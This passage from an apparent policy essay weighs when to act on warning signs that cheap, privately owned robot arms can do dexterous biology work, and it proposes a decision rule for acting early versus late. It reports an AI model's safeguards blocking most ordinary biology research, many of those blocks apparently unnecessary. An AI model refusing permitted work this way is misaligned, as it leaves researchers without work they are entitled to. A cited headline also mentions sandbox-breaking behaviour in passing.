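Facility checks don't cover robots that people own. BioProVLA-Agent's arm cost about $800, and anyone can download WetRobo's code. If dexterity spreads through robots like these, the remaining checks are on access to capable models and the supply of materials, and assessors shouldn't count a cloud laboratory's screening as protection. Each warning level for robots also needs a roadmap for the response and someone responsible for it, or a robot could reach that level without anyone acting. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo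 and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop whose participants attached preliminary roadmaps and responsibilities to their proposed measures.

### Warning too early and too late

Acting too early mostly hurts people doing harmless work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Fable, the public version of the model, block most biology research tasks. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and says the protection is just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Similar rules for laboratory robots could delay machines that save biologists hours of passaging cells, and a few false alarms might lead laboratories to ignore a real one.

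Acting too late is harder to reverse than acting too early, because a cloud laboratory can change its rules in a day, but nobody can recall software from thousands of privately owned arms. However, a warning level of 3.2%, chosen to give two years' notice of 0.2% at the fast rate, would give eight years' notice at the slow rate, which is a long time to maintain expensive restrictions.

A simple rule is to act when the probability that robots are about to reach the target exceeds the loss from acting early divided by the loss from acting late. If the loss from acting late is 20 times as large, any chance above 5% is enough. Recording who does the handling takes an assessor an afternoon, so it is worth doing even if that chance is tiny. Restricting ordinary biology would cause a much larger loss, so it should wait until outside testers have seen a robot do the work in laboratories its developers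 didn't prepare.
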